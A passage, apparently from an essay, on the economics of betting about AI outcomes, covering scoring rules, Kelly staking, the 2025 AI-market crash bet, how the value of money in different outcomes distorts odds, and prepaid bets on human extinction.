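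The rule also works poorly for disagreements about unlikely events. If Alice thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and Bob thinks 0.1%, they differ by a factor of ten but by less than one percentage point. With d at $25,000, the pot would be $450 and each would expect to win about $2. They would do better to bargain over the odds directly and accept some shading.

Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments on Garrabrant's post. After the $20 bet, Alice still has $13 of her $25, Bob has $17, and they disagree as much as before, so both would welcome a second bet. If Alice foresees one, she may gain by understating her belief in the first round to get better odds in the second. Garrabrant accepted that his rule leaves possible profit unused, and said that designers of such rules often have to choose between honesty and using up every profitable trade. Freeman, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan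 (2017) later proved a similar result in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*. They showed that no betting scheme can at once make honesty a best policy, let everyone expect at least to break even, never lose money for its organizer, and leave no profitable bet unmade.

Bob may also know something that Alice doesn't. Witkowski and colleagues observe that the theory of betting usually treats beliefs as fixed, because bettors by definition agree to disagree. In practice, hearing Bob say 40% might move Alice from 80% to 65%. Stating her honest belief was still her best choice at the time, but the bet is now worth $1 to her instead of $4, and if she moves below 60% she will regret making it. It is therefore worth asking, before betting on a date for AI, why the other person is so willing to bet.

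The argument for honesty also assumes that people care about the money. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who give an event 80% and 90%, where only the one with the better score gets a prize. If both are honest, the forecaster at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen. Someone who bets on AI mainly to be seen as right has much the same incentive.

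### When more than two people want to bet

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), published ten years before Garrabrant's post, gives a payment rule for any number of people. Each person receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always sum to zero. With two people and the quadratic score, this rule is the same as Even Odds.

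With three people, the one in the middle can profit whatever happens, at the expense of the other two. Suppose they give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and d is $25. If the event happens, the first gains $5.50, the second gains $1 and the third pays $6.50. If it doesn't, the first pays $9.50, the second again gains $1 and the third gains $8.50. The guaranteed $1 may be a reasonable reward for holding a moderate opinion, but people who came to bet against each other might disagree.

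Researchers have designed schemes that avoid such sure profits, and others that let bettors choose their own stakes. In *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms*, Freeman, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan compared six of them using predictions for 1,643 American football matches, with between 64 and 1,574 people predicting each match. With equal stakes, the standard scheme based on the Brier score gave bettors an expected profit, by their own beliefs, of about 9% of their stakes. A version without sure profits gave about 5%. The double clinching auction, which is designed to arrange as many trades as possible between people without giving them a reason to lie about their beliefs, gave about 33%.

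A racetrack-style pool goes further and leaves no profitable trade unmade, but Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, acknowledge that it does not give people an incentive to report their true beliefs. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, show that a scheme can have all the desired properties at once if a lottery partly decides the payouts. The better forecaster can then lose by chance, which few friends would want. Separate bets between pairs are much easier for a handful of people, and the five parties to the growth bet chose them.

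### How much of one's money to stake

Alice still needs a way to choose the size of d. If she considers only expected profit, she should bet as much as she can, because doubling a good bet doubles its expected profit. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out that under the standard multi-person scheme, a bettor who cares only about expected profit should stake nothing if she expects to score below the group's average, and otherwise stake as much as the rules allow. They wanted the stakes of language models to reflect each model's expected advantage over the others, so they added a charge that grows with the square of the stake.

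People have a natural reason for caution, which is that they can go broke. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, tells a bettor to choose the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest over many bets. This amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of her wealth. If she gives her side a probability p of winning and the price implies x, the best fraction of her wealth to stake is

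f = (p − x)/(1 − x)

At a price of 60%, Alice should stake (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4, or half of her money. Bob gives his side a 60% chance and pays a price of 40%, so he should stake a third of his. If each has $24, they will stake $12 and $8, which are the Even Odds stakes for a $20 bet. If they each had some other equal amount, the stakes would change in size but not in ratio. Two Kelly bettors with equal wealth always agree on a bet at the midpoint between their probabilities. If Alice were three times as rich as Bob, they would agree on a price of 70%, which is closer to her belief and gives Bob better odds. In *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, Johnstone (2007) developed a related analogy between Kilgour and Gerchak's payments and Kelly bets.

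Half of one's wealth is far too much for nearly anyone to stake on a single disagreement, mainly because the formula assumes Alice's 80% is correct. If the true chance is 70%, the right stake is a quarter of her wealth, and staking half would shrink her wealth slightly on average over many such bets. Gamblers who use the rule therefore often stake half or a quarter of the amount it gives. For a bet on AI that runs for years, "wealth" should include only money the bettor could do without until the deadline.

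### The AI crash bet of 2025

On 8 May 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, and a forum writer who posts as Remmelt announced a bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. As *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets out, a crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
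- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the last one of 2026.

Remmelt staked $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000, which implied a 16.7% probability that Remmelt would win. Remmelt put that probability at roughly 25% and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so by their own estimates Remmelt expected to gain about $2,500 and Abramovitch about $3,800.

The midpoint of their beliefs is 14.5%. At those odds Remmelt would have staked about $4,240 against the same $25,000, and each would have expected to make about $3,070. The 16.7% they reached by haggling is close to that midpoint, but their stakes were much larger than Even Odds would have set with d at $25,000. Remmelt would have staked about $1,520 and Abramovitch $8,980, and each would have expected a profit of $1,100. They would have had to set d at nearly $70,000 for Abramovitch's stake to reach $25,000.

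Abramovitch wanted a large bet, and had offered a larger one, because he thinks bigger sums force people to be more serious. Another reader replied that the sum matters only relative to a person's means, and Remmelt, who did not have a high income, agreed. Under the Kelly rule, Remmelt should have staked 10% of available wealth at the agreed price, so a $5,000 stake suits someone with $50,000. Abramovitch put the chance at 4%, which would have justified staking 76% of his available wealth. If he had put it at 10%, still well below the price, the figure would have been 40%.

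The two had bargained over the criteria as well as the odds. Remmelt first wanted to measure investment in AI companies, while Abramovitch wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates or tariffs and worried that one huge funding round could distort the totals. They settled on revenue, although Remmelt thought the most likely crash was one in which investors pulled out but most customers kept paying. Remmelt called this a trade-off for having asked for high odds. No rule for setting odds can account for such a trade, because these rules take the claim as given, and a bettor can lose more by conceding on the wording than they gain from better odds.

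That seems to have happened here. Eleven days after the announcement, Remmelt lowered the estimate to about one in eight, finding it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving while revenues were growing. At 12.5%, Remmelt's expected loss on the bet was $1,250, but Remmelt kept to it. If they had used the lower estimate from the start, the range of agreement would have been 4% to 12.5%, and 16.7% would have been outside it.

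In 2026, the commenter Bousfield worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and, on a cautious estimate, another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years, and the Nvidia criterion alone was not enough for Remmelt to win. Abramovitch replied in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that he had reached the same conclusion about a month earlier and had asked Remmelt for payment. He also offered to make a similar bet again.

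The result is weaker evidence about the two forecasters than the $5,000 might suggest. Remmelt had put the chance of no crash at 75%, and Abramovitch had put it at 96%. Somebody who trusted them equally beforehand should now favor Abramovitch by only about 56 to 44.

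## When money is worth more in one outcome than in the other

The calculations for Alice and Bob assumed that a dollar was worth the same to them in every outcome. When it is not, the difference is measured by the relative value of money, k, which is what a dollar is worth to a bettor if the event happens divided by what it is worth if the event does not happen.

A boom would probably push k below 1 for anyone it made richer, because an extra dollar matters less to people who have more money. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) uses this effect to argue that faster technological progress makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety. For a rough figure, suppose the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a person's consumption, much as the Kelly rule assumes for wealth. If the boom doubles the person's consumption, k is one half.

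In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one reader expected extra money to become more valuable after AGI because it might buy a longer life. Another agreed this was possible but said it depended on the price, including how much more a second added century would cost than the first. That reader still expected k to fall, because new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption without reversing it.

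For people who live on their wages, k could be well above 1. Unemployment benefits usually last only six months to a year, and many freelancers get none (AI Frontiers, *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*). It is uncertain how many workers would be in this position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports the view that most jobs would survive even AGI because they are not worth automating.

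Money could also become more useful because it could buy more. Even very rich people find it hard to turn money into first-rate work today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. If AI systems did the engineering, anyone with capital could pay for it. But OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play in a world with AGI.

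### Adjusting a belief for the value of money

Say a bettor believes the event has probability p. She wins W dollars if it happens and loses L dollars if it does not. She expects to gain if

pkW > (1 − p)L

The implied probability of the bet is L/(W + L), so the same condition says that the implied probability must be lower than

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

She therefore bets as if this were her probability. The adjustment is simpler in odds, where she multiplies her odds on the event by k. If her probability is 30%, her odds are 3 to 7. When k is one half, they become 1.5 to 7, which is a probability of 17.6%.

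The growth bet's 4:1 odds imply a probability of 20%, so she refuses. If she staked $10,000 to win $40,000, she would expect to lose $1,000, measured in dollars at their worth without fast growth. Someone who puts the chance of fast growth at 5% and has the same k acts as if it were 2.6%. He would take the other side, but has nobody to bet with. If he offers $80,000 instead, the odds are 8:1 and the implied probability is 11.1%. She now expects to gain $5,000 and he expects to gain $7,500. The larger offer costs him less than it seems, because he would pay the extra $40,000 only if fast growth happens, when each dollar is worth half as much to him too.

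A k of one half is probably too low for the growth bet, at least if the winner spends the money soon. If her consumption has risen by only the 15% needed to settle the bet, k is about 0.87 and she breaks even at 22% instead of 20%. At 15% a year, her consumption would take five years to double. A much lower k makes sense for someone whose income would grow far faster than the average, or who plans to save the winnings while the boom continues.

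When k is above 1, people accept bets that their beliefs alone would not justify. A translator who gives fast growth a 10% chance, but would need money three times as badly if it came, acts as if the chance were 25%. She would take the fast-growth side at 4:1, and an onlooker would wrongly conclude that she put the chance above 20%. The lowest belief at which a person would take that side depends heavily on k:

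| Relative value of money (k) | Lowest belief at 4:1 | Lowest belief at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% |

If k, the value of a dollar in a boom relative to its value otherwise, is the same for both bettors, they can always correct for it by changing the odds. If it differs, there may be no odds at which both would accept the bet they had in mind. Suppose Ann thinks a boom has a 30% chance and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance, so her odds on a boom are almost four times his. They can agree on odds for her to bet on the boom and him to bet against it as long as her k is more than about a quarter of his. If a boom would leave Ben's finances unchanged but make a dollar worth a fifth as much to Ann, she would bet as if the chance were 8%, which is below his 10%. The only bet that could then suit both would have Ben betting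 on the boom and Ann betting against it, although she thinks a boom is three times as likely as he does.

### Why odds alone cannot reveal a belief

The event might make k differ from 1 in two ways. It may change how much money a person has, or how useful a given amount of money is to her. Economists call the second case state-dependent utility. Either change makes it hard to work out what she believes from the bets she accepts.

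In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) examine three ways of getting an expert to reveal a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. In a lottery, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known random chance. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert says what it is worth to her. All three methods recover her belief if every extra dollar is worth the same to her. If extra dollars are worth less as she gets richer, the lottery works only if she has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and promissory notes require that too, and their payoffs must also be close to zero. If she has another stake, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

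The lottery looks as if it should get round the problem, because the prize is the same on both sides. But suppose Ann believes 30% and k is one half. A promise of $100 if the boom happens is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $100, or $15, to her. A ticket that pays $100 with a random chance x can pay out with or without a boom, so it is worth

x × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) × $100 = $85x

She is indifferent when x is 17.6%, the same number she would reveal by betting. Even Odds has the same limitation, because her most profitable answer under that rule is 17.6%, although she believes 30%.

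A difference in wealth is easier to deal with. In an online discussion of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, a commenter imagined one bettor with $10,000 and another with $100, each with well-being equal to the square root of their wealth. If the richer bettor gives the poorer one $21, her well-being rises from 10 to 11 points, while his falls by only about a tenth of a point. Paying him $57 later would leave her two points below where she began, but he would need $425 to end up two points above where he began. The commenter concluded that two people can bet only if they care about money to about the same degree.

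This goes too far, because each side only needs to expect some gain, and the gains don't have to be equal. If the poorer bettor risks $10 to win $40, she breaks even at 22%, compared with 20% for someone who counts only dollars. If she risks $50 to win $200, she breaks even at 29%. Her low wealth limits how much she should stake, and a small enough bet almost removes the distortion. But a small bet doesn't change k. Under the same square-root rule, a boom that quadruples a person's wealth halves the value of each extra dollar, whether they bet $1 or $1,000.

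Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, extends the argument to markets. The probabilities implied by prices, called risk-neutral probabilities in finance, combine each trader's beliefs with how much money is worth to that trader in each outcome. Traders adjust their holdings until their risk-neutral probabilities agree, even though their beliefs may still differ. If an exchange priced an AI boom at 15% and Ann could trade there as much as she liked, she would keep trading until her own risk-neutral probability was also 15%. Any odds she then offered a friend would reflect the market price and reveal little about her.

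Nau does not think this is necessarily a problem, and it isn't one for a bettor, who needs only the combined number to decide whether to bet. But it can mislead anyone who treats the odds of a public bet as a forecast. The parties can help by publishing their probabilities separately, as Remmelt and Abramovitch did for the AI crash bet, although such a bet doesn't reward them for stating those probabilities honestly.

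### Choosing the unit of payment

Bettors can also deal with k by promising something other than a fixed number of dollars. Let R be the real value of the unit of payment if the event happens, divided by its real value if it does not. The same formula then applies with kR in place of k. If k is one half, a unit with R = 2 cancels the distortion.

Indexing to consumer prices, as in the growth bet, keeps R at 1. If prices double before the bet settles, Moll will owe $80,000, worth $40,000 in August 2026 dollars. If AI causes prices to halve, he will owe $20,000. The adjustment protects the winner from inflation, but a winner who has become rich will still have little use for the money.

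The stakes in Barnett's growth bets are tied to share prices. If he wins his bet with Sanders, he gets the market value at settlement of $4,000 invested in VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, on 1 July 2023. If he loses, he owes the value of $1,000 invested on the same day. The stakes in his bet with Caplan, also at 4:1, are the value of $2,000 and $500 invested in the index on 27 July 2023. Caplan explained on Bet On It that $2,000 in ordinary dollars would be "a trivial sum in 2043" if Barnett was right.

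Suppose share prices would be twice as high in 2043 after explosive growth as without it. Caplan would then pay Barnett eight times what Barnett would otherwise pay him, so the bet is effectively at 8:1, and neither of them had to estimate k in 2023. Each can also buy the shares at the start and hold them until the result, so they don't lose the return on their money during a long wait.

Shares help only if they do well in the outcome that makes money less valuable. The biggest gains from AI might go to private or foreign companies outside the index, or high interest rates might hold share prices down. The terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett also leave out dividends. At an assumed 1.5% a year, reinvesting them would add about a third to the payment by 2043. For someone who would lose her wages in the boom, shares increase the distortion. If k and R are both 2, she acts as if k were 4, so her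 bet is an even poorer guide to her beliefs.

A payment tied to US output per person would follow average income more closely than one tied to consumer prices. If Moll owed a fixed fraction of output per person, his debt would double when output per person doubled. This would exactly offset a k of one half for someone whose consumption followed the average. It would not suit someone whose income fell while the average rose. The parties could use a fraction of the winner's own income instead, but then the winner could gain by overstating it, and a winner with no job would get nothing.

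No single unit works for Caplan's bet with Karnofsky. Karnofsky wins $5,000, adjusted for consumer prices, if world output at any time up to the end of 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Suppose world output would double by 2044 without either extreme, and Karnofsky's consumption follows it. In a boom, he would consume twice as much as he otherwise would, so k is one half. In a collapse, he would consume a quarter as much, so k is 4. He would break even at a 29% chance of a boom if he ruled out a collapse, or at a 5% chance of a collapse if he ruled out a boom. Paying in shares would be worse, because they would be worth least in a collapse, when he would need the money most.

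Two separate payouts would work better. On those assumptions, $10,000 after a boom and $1,250 after a collapse would each be worth as much to Karnofsky as $5,000 in an ordinary year. Caplan's side would change too, since the payouts would depend on how likely he thought each extreme was. They would have had to negotiate two sets of odds instead of one, but the terms would have shown more about what each of them believed.

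### Winnings that go to charity

When the winnings go to charity, k depends on how much good a donation does in each outcome. In offering his bet on superintelligence, Grilo assumed that the good a donation does would not vary much over time, because donors should keep moving money to the years in which it does the most good until the differences disappear.

A critic of the offer thought donations after superintelligence might do orders of magnitude less good, because people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety. He compared the bet to one that paid out just after the government announced a nuclear war and told everyone to seek shelter. Grilo preferred a comparison with the Cuban missile crisis, when people could still do a lot to reduce the danger.

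Grilo's argument about donors doesn't show that k equals 1. A donor who moves money between years can make a dollar today do as much good as a dollar in 2029 does on average. But that average covers both worlds with superintelligence and worlds without it, and a dollar may do far more good in one kind than in the other.

The critic also went too far in concluding that no bet of this kind could be rational for both of them. Suppose the critic gave superintelligence a 60% chance and k was one tenth. He would act as if the chance were 13%, so he should accept odds of 10:1, and Grilo should offer them if he put the chance well below 9%. If k were one hundredth, Grilo would have to risk $10,000 to win less than $150, so a bet would still be possible but hardly worth arranging. A bet becomes impossible at any odds only when k is zero, as in human extinction.

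The value of the winnings also depends on which charity receives them. Grilo's would go to animal welfare, where a donation might do similar good with or without superintelligence. The terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* suggest that MacAskill's could go to groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. A $40,000 donation to such a group may do more good than it would today if explosive growth begins while companies are still struggling to control their systems, but it may do almost none if that struggle is already over.

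### Cancelling the debt if things go well

Yudkowsky once proposed a market in which people would bet on when gold would become worthless. Those who expected an early date would receive an ounce a year until that date. If gold still had value then, they would pay back two ounces a year. He said he would want a clause cancelling the debt if a friendly superintelligence arrived, even if markets survived.

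The clause cancels the debt if a friendly superintelligence arrives, which is the outcome borrowers hope for. But a reader asked why anyone would mind repaying then, since money would matter so little. The clause's cost to the lender depends on how much he would value money in that outcome. Suppose he expects a 90% chance of getting $200 back, including a 15% chance that he is repaid after a friendly superintelligence arrives. The clause lowers his chance of repayment to 75%, so if he values a dollar equally in every outcome, he should ask for $240 instead. If money would be nearly worthless to him after a friendly superintelligence arrives, he needs very little extra to accept the clause. Either way, the parties would have to agree on whether the superintelligence was friendly, which could be harder to settle than the original bet.

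The economist Robin Hanson objected that the market would just reproduce ordinary interest rates. Those rates reflect both people's preference for having money sooner and their beliefs about whether anyone will have to repay. The two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky later accepted the objection.

### Bettors with something to lose

Differences in k can also make a bet worthwhile for people who agree about the future. Suppose a translator and an investor both give an AI boom a 20% chance. The boom would cost her work, so her k is 2, and it would make him rich, so his is one half. She stakes $100 against his $400:

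Translator: 0.2 × 2 × $400 − 0.8 × $100 = $80

Investor: 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × 0.5 × $400 = $40

Each expects to be better off, although both expect only to break even in dollars. The bet is a hedge for both of them, and hedging can mean betting against one's own forecast. An engineer who keeps her savings in an AI company's shares may be wise to bet on slow progress even if she fully expects the shares to soar, in case they don't.

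A private bet is a clumsy way for millions of workers to insure themselves. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* proposes a market for this insurance. The insured event might be a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A firm buys a broad mix of stocks, bonds and real estate, and splits each share of that mix into two claims. One becomes the full share if the event happens by a set date, and the other if it doesn't. Workers buy the claims on the event, gradually if they like, and investors buy the other claims.

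The two prices should always add up to the price of the whole share, so the firm takes no risk by splitting it. If a share costs $100 and workers pay $5 for their claim, investors pay $95 for the other claim. The investors are in effect selling insurance. If most jobs disappear, the workers own ordinary assets that they can sell to live on, which have probably kept much of their value.

The scheme pays only for a huge disaster. A translator who lost her job while most other people kept theirs would get nothing. The people with the least savings would have the highest k but could afford the fewest claims.

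### Betting on protective policies

The researcher Simon Lermen has suggested that people who fear AI should bet on policies that might protect them. They could bet that the US will pass a moratorium on new data centers or sign an agreement with China on the most advanced AI. If the policy is adopted, they expect to live longer and have more use for the winnings. If it isn't, they lose money they did not expect to have much time to spend. They can make the bet with anyone who has a view on whether the policy will be adopted, whatever that person thinks about extinction.

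Suppose he thinks a law has a 20% chance of passing, and that he has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it does not. If money is useful to him only while he is alive, k is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and he should bet as if the law had a 31% chance of passing. If the law would raise his chance of survival only from 50% to 55%, he should bet as if it had just under a 22% chance, and trading fees could easily cancel the benefit of that small difference from 20%.

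These figures assume that he pays after the result, but buyers on an exchange pay at the start. If he would otherwise spend the money now, a contract that pays $1 if the law passes is worth 18 cents to him (0.2 × 0.9 × $1), less than the 20 cents it would be worth if he were sure to survive. On an exchange, the proposal therefore works only for money that he would otherwise save.

A reader replied that money might matter most in middling outcomes, when decent policies pass or narrowly fail, because donations can still help then. In this reader's view, the danger is over if excellent policies pass, and the cause is lost if nothing comes close to passing. The reader meant money for reducing the risk, while Lermen had meant money for the bettor's own use. Another reader doubted that personal wealth would matter much if good policy led to a superintelligence that served everyone, since only a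 few prestige goods would still be scarce.

The distinction can reverse the bet. Say a donor gives a law a 20% chance of passing, a 30% chance of narrowly failing and a 50% chance of getting nowhere. She thinks a dollar would do 1 unit of good if it passed, 3 if it narrowly failed and 0.2 if it got nowhere. The average without the law is

(0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.25

so k is 1/1.25, or 0.8. She should bet as if the law had a 16.7% chance. At a price of 20 cents, she would do better to bet against the law she supports.

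For the same reason, these bets are weak evidence of how afraid somebody is. A person who pays 30 cents for a contract that trades at 20 may be terrified of AI, or may just be more confident than other traders that Congress will pass a moratorium. Another objection was that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to block it. An incentive that small hardly matters in a fight over national policy, but the bettor also can't spend the $100 on campaigning for the moratorium until the bet is over.

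## Bets on human extinction: paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet on extinction, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, because money would be worthless to the pessimist after extinction. If people survive, the pessimist repays the money with a premium.

Yudkowsky came to the idea in August 2007, after seeing another poll about when superintelligence would arrive. He thought a betting market might be slightly less worthless than a poll, but nobody can easily sell a bet that pays only if the market ceases to exist. In his gold market, the yearly payments therefore change direction. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it to happen in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, then receives two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. The second person thus gets back two ounces for each one paid ten years earlier, a return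 of 7.2% a year. If gold lost its value in 2025, they would break even, because the first person would have received ten ounces and paid back ten.

Such a market would not show which event the bettors expected, because an engineered plague and a friendly superintelligence that made gold pointless would both end the payments. Yudkowsky thought it would be enough to ask them.

Hanson objected that such bets only reveal interest rates, which depend on personal risks as well as beliefs about a catastrophe. Another reader gave the example of an old man who cares nothing for his heirs. He would happily take an ounce a year and die without paying his side of the bet.

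Yudkowsky at first defended the market by arguing that its traders would at least be thinking about superintelligence. Hanson doubted that anyone could ensure this, since traders would think about whatever they expected to affect the price. When the idea came up again in the 2012 forum discussion *Betting on bad futures*, Yudkowsky said he should have admitted the mistake at once.

If Hanson is right, people can already bet on the end of the world in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of AI powerful enough to transform the economy would raise real interest rates whether people expected it to make them rich or to kill them, because either way they would have less reason to save. In their simplest calculation, the real interest rate is 1% for impatience plus the growth rate of the economy, so if growth were certain to jump from 2% to 30%, the rate would rise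 from 3% to 31%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that extinction risk acts like extra impatience, because it is better to consume before the risk materializes. If everyone came to expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, real rates should rise by about 5 percentage points.

Real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow and his co-authors discuss, but this is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. Yudkowsky argued that a trader who foresees a disaster makes money when other people see it coming too, which would never happen if extinction were sudden. Informed traders would then have no reason to move the price. It is also uncertain whether rapid growth would raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.

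### When each side gains

A private bet avoids one of Hanson's difficulties, because both people know what they are betting about. The economist Garett Jones described the simplest version at Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects a premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. For $1 today, Jones suggested a repayment after 12 years of $2 (5.9% a year) if the pessimist can put up collateral, or perhaps $4 (12.2% a year) if she can't. An optimist who was content with a safe $2 would accept the unsecured $4 if he thought the chance of being paid was at least 50%.

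In general, the optimist pays X now, and the pessimist repays R after T years if people survive. R is in real terms, so the amount repaid rises with consumer prices. Let p be the pessimist's probability of extinction before the repayment is due.

**Compared with doing nothing.** The pessimist prefers money now to money later at some yearly discount rate ρ. She gains if X is more than the present value of what she expects to repay, (1 − p)R / (1 + ρ)^T. This is true if

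p > 1 − X(1 + ρ)^T / R

The discount rate here has to be the one she would use if she were sure to survive. Otherwise, she counts the risk of extinction twice.

Suppose the pessimist receives $100 now, has to repay $200 later, and has a discount rate of 5% a year. If the repayment is due in 13 years, the bet is worth taking if she puts the chance of extinction by then above 6%. If it is due in 3.67 years, the chance has to be above 40%. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $189 in 13 years, so only $11 of the repayment is a penalty for being wrong. In 3.67 years it grows to $120, so the penalty is $80.

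The discount rate matters much more in the longer bet. At 2%, the pessimist must think extinction is at least 35% likely to gain from the 13-year bet. At 8%, she gains even if she is certain that everyone will survive. For the shorter bet, the same change in the discount rate lowers the threshold only from 46% to 34%.

*Bets Registry*, a list compiled by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues for the forum LessWrong, includes an extreme case. Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts agreed to exchange $100 in 2012 for $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if ordinary human life, including old age, work and natural birth, still exists. The implied interest rate is 0.7% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, $200 in a hundred years is worth about $1.50 today, so whoever receives the $100 gains regardless of what they believe about the future.

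**Compared with a loan.** If the pessimist can borrow X at a real interest rate b, she will owe X(1 + b)^T if people survive and nothing if they don't. The bet is better for her only if

R < X(1 + b)^T

The pessimist's belief about extinction shouldn't affect her choice between the bet and a bank loan, because extinction would cancel either debt. The economist Scott Sumner made this point under Caplan's 2017 announcement, asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should refuse a bet that costs 21% a year if a bank will lend her the same money at 8%.

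A comparison between the bet and a loan has to treat inflation the same way on both sides. One commenter calculated that Yudkowsky would owe $213 on a 13-year loan at 6%, and concluded that there was almost no difference. But the $200 he owes Caplan is adjusted for inflation, unlike the loan repayment. If inflation averaged 2.5%, the bet would cost him about $276, so the loan would be much cheaper.

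**From the optimist's side.** He could have invested X elsewhere at a real return r. If s is his probability that people survive and c is the chance that the pessimist repays him if they do, he gains if

s × c > X(1 + r)^T / R

To break even, Caplan needs a 94% chance of Yudkowsky paying him if the real interest rate is 5%, or a 65% chance if it is 2%. Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. A commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

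For an optimist, s is so close to 1 that his exact belief about extinction hardly matters. If Grilo had put the yearly risk at one in a thousand instead of one in ten million, the value of his bet with Colbourn would have fallen by less than half a percent. The risk that Colbourn does not pay matters far more.

### The terms of four bets

Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. In 2024, Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI in return for Colbourn's promise of €20,000. bruce (2025) announced a similar arrangement with Colbourn in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. Colbourn will repay a $5,000 donation to PauseAI US in two parts. Caplan and Colbourn made their bet in 2026. The last column of the table gives the probability at which the pessimist breaks even compared with doing nothing, at a 5% discount rate.

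| Bet | Optimist pays | Pessimist repays, in real terms | Implied interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 40% |
| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 33% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 19% or more | 39% or more |

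The 33% figure assumes that the yearly risk stays constant until January 2028. In the post, bruce calls the implied odds less favorable than Grilo's. The total repayment is lower, at 1.5 times the donation instead of twice, but the first part is due after 16 months, so the implied interest rate is almost the same.

Caplan and Colbourn copied the doubling from the 2017 bet without adjusting it for the shorter period. Caplan noted that this made it a much better deal for him, and argued that people who fear AI should also find his defeat easier to foresee in 2026 than in 2017. Colbourn's break-even probability is over six times Yudkowsky's. A repayment of about $320 would have kept it at Yudkowsky's 6%.

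Grilo's terms also favored him, as the optimist. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. In 2024 money, at a discount rate of 5%, Colbourn's expected gain was about €1,600, while Grilo's was about €6,700 if he was sure Colbourn would pay. A repayment of €15,900 would have given each of them an expected gain of €3,300. If Grilo saw a 10% risk of default and Colbourn fully intended to pay, the repayment that gave them equal expected gains would have been about €17,100.

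Grilo estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. He subtracted the €10,000 he had paid from 90% of the €20,000 he was owed and converted the difference into dollars. He did not subtract the return he could have earned on the €10,000 in the meantime. At his own figure of 5% a year, the gain is closer to $6,600.

The bets also define survival differently. Yudkowsky has to repay Caplan if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Colbourn owes Grilo if he or any of his heirs are alive. Colbourn owes bruce only if more than a billion people are alive, so he would not have to pay after a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten. One reader offered the same bet with a threshold of five billion, though he doubted the change would make much difference.

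Yudkowsky's bet covers only destruction by AI that nobody has successfully aligned with human values. If a person used AI to end the world deliberately, Caplan would officially win. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if the world ended.

The heirs clauses distinguish extinction from ordinary death. If Yudkowsky dies before 2030, whoever inherits more than $200 from him takes over the debt. This protects Caplan, but it does not change the incentives of a borrower who doesn't care about his heirs, like the old man in the discussion of the gold market.

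All four repayments rise with inflation. Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that if the official US index became useless, they would choose another or ask a third party. Grilo's debt is in euros but is adjusted for US consumer prices, so its real value in Europe will depend partly on whether US inflation is higher than Europe's.

### Separating the interest from the odds

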